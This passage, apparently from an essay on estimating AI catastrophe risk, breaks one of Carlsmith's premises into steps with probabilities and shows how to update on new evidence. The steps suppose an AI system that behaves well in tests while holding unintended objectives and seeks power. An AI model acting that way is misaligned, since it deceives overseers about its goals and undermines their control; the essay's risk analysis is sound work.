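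| A system can behave well in tests while having objectives its developers didn't intend | Checked: the reader studied one published test in full | 90% |
| Such a system would seek power, not just benefit from having it | Own judgement, after reading Thorstad | 60% |
| Preventing this would be much harder than making the system look safe | Trust: specialists disagree | 30% to 80% |

Multiplying the steps gives a probability between 15% and 41% for the premise. With Carlsmith's original figures for the other five premises, the overall risk is between 2% and 5%. The whole range comes from the last step, which the reader can't judge and on which specialists disagree. The reader would learn more by finding out why specialists disagree about that step, or whether anyone has trained a system out of unwanted behaviour and shown that it didn't return under new conditions, than by reading another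 essay about how useful power is, which would barely change the estimate.

The marks also help the reader respond to news. If the published test turns out to be flawed, they should lower the second figure. If a famous researcher who has never studied the last step announces that everyone will die, they have little reason to change anything.

Splitting a premise into steps can make its estimated probability too low, as Carlsmith warned about his own six premises. The reader could guard against this by first writing down a probability for the whole premise. If that estimate is 60% and the steps give at most 41%, one of the two is wrong, and the reader should find out which before using either.
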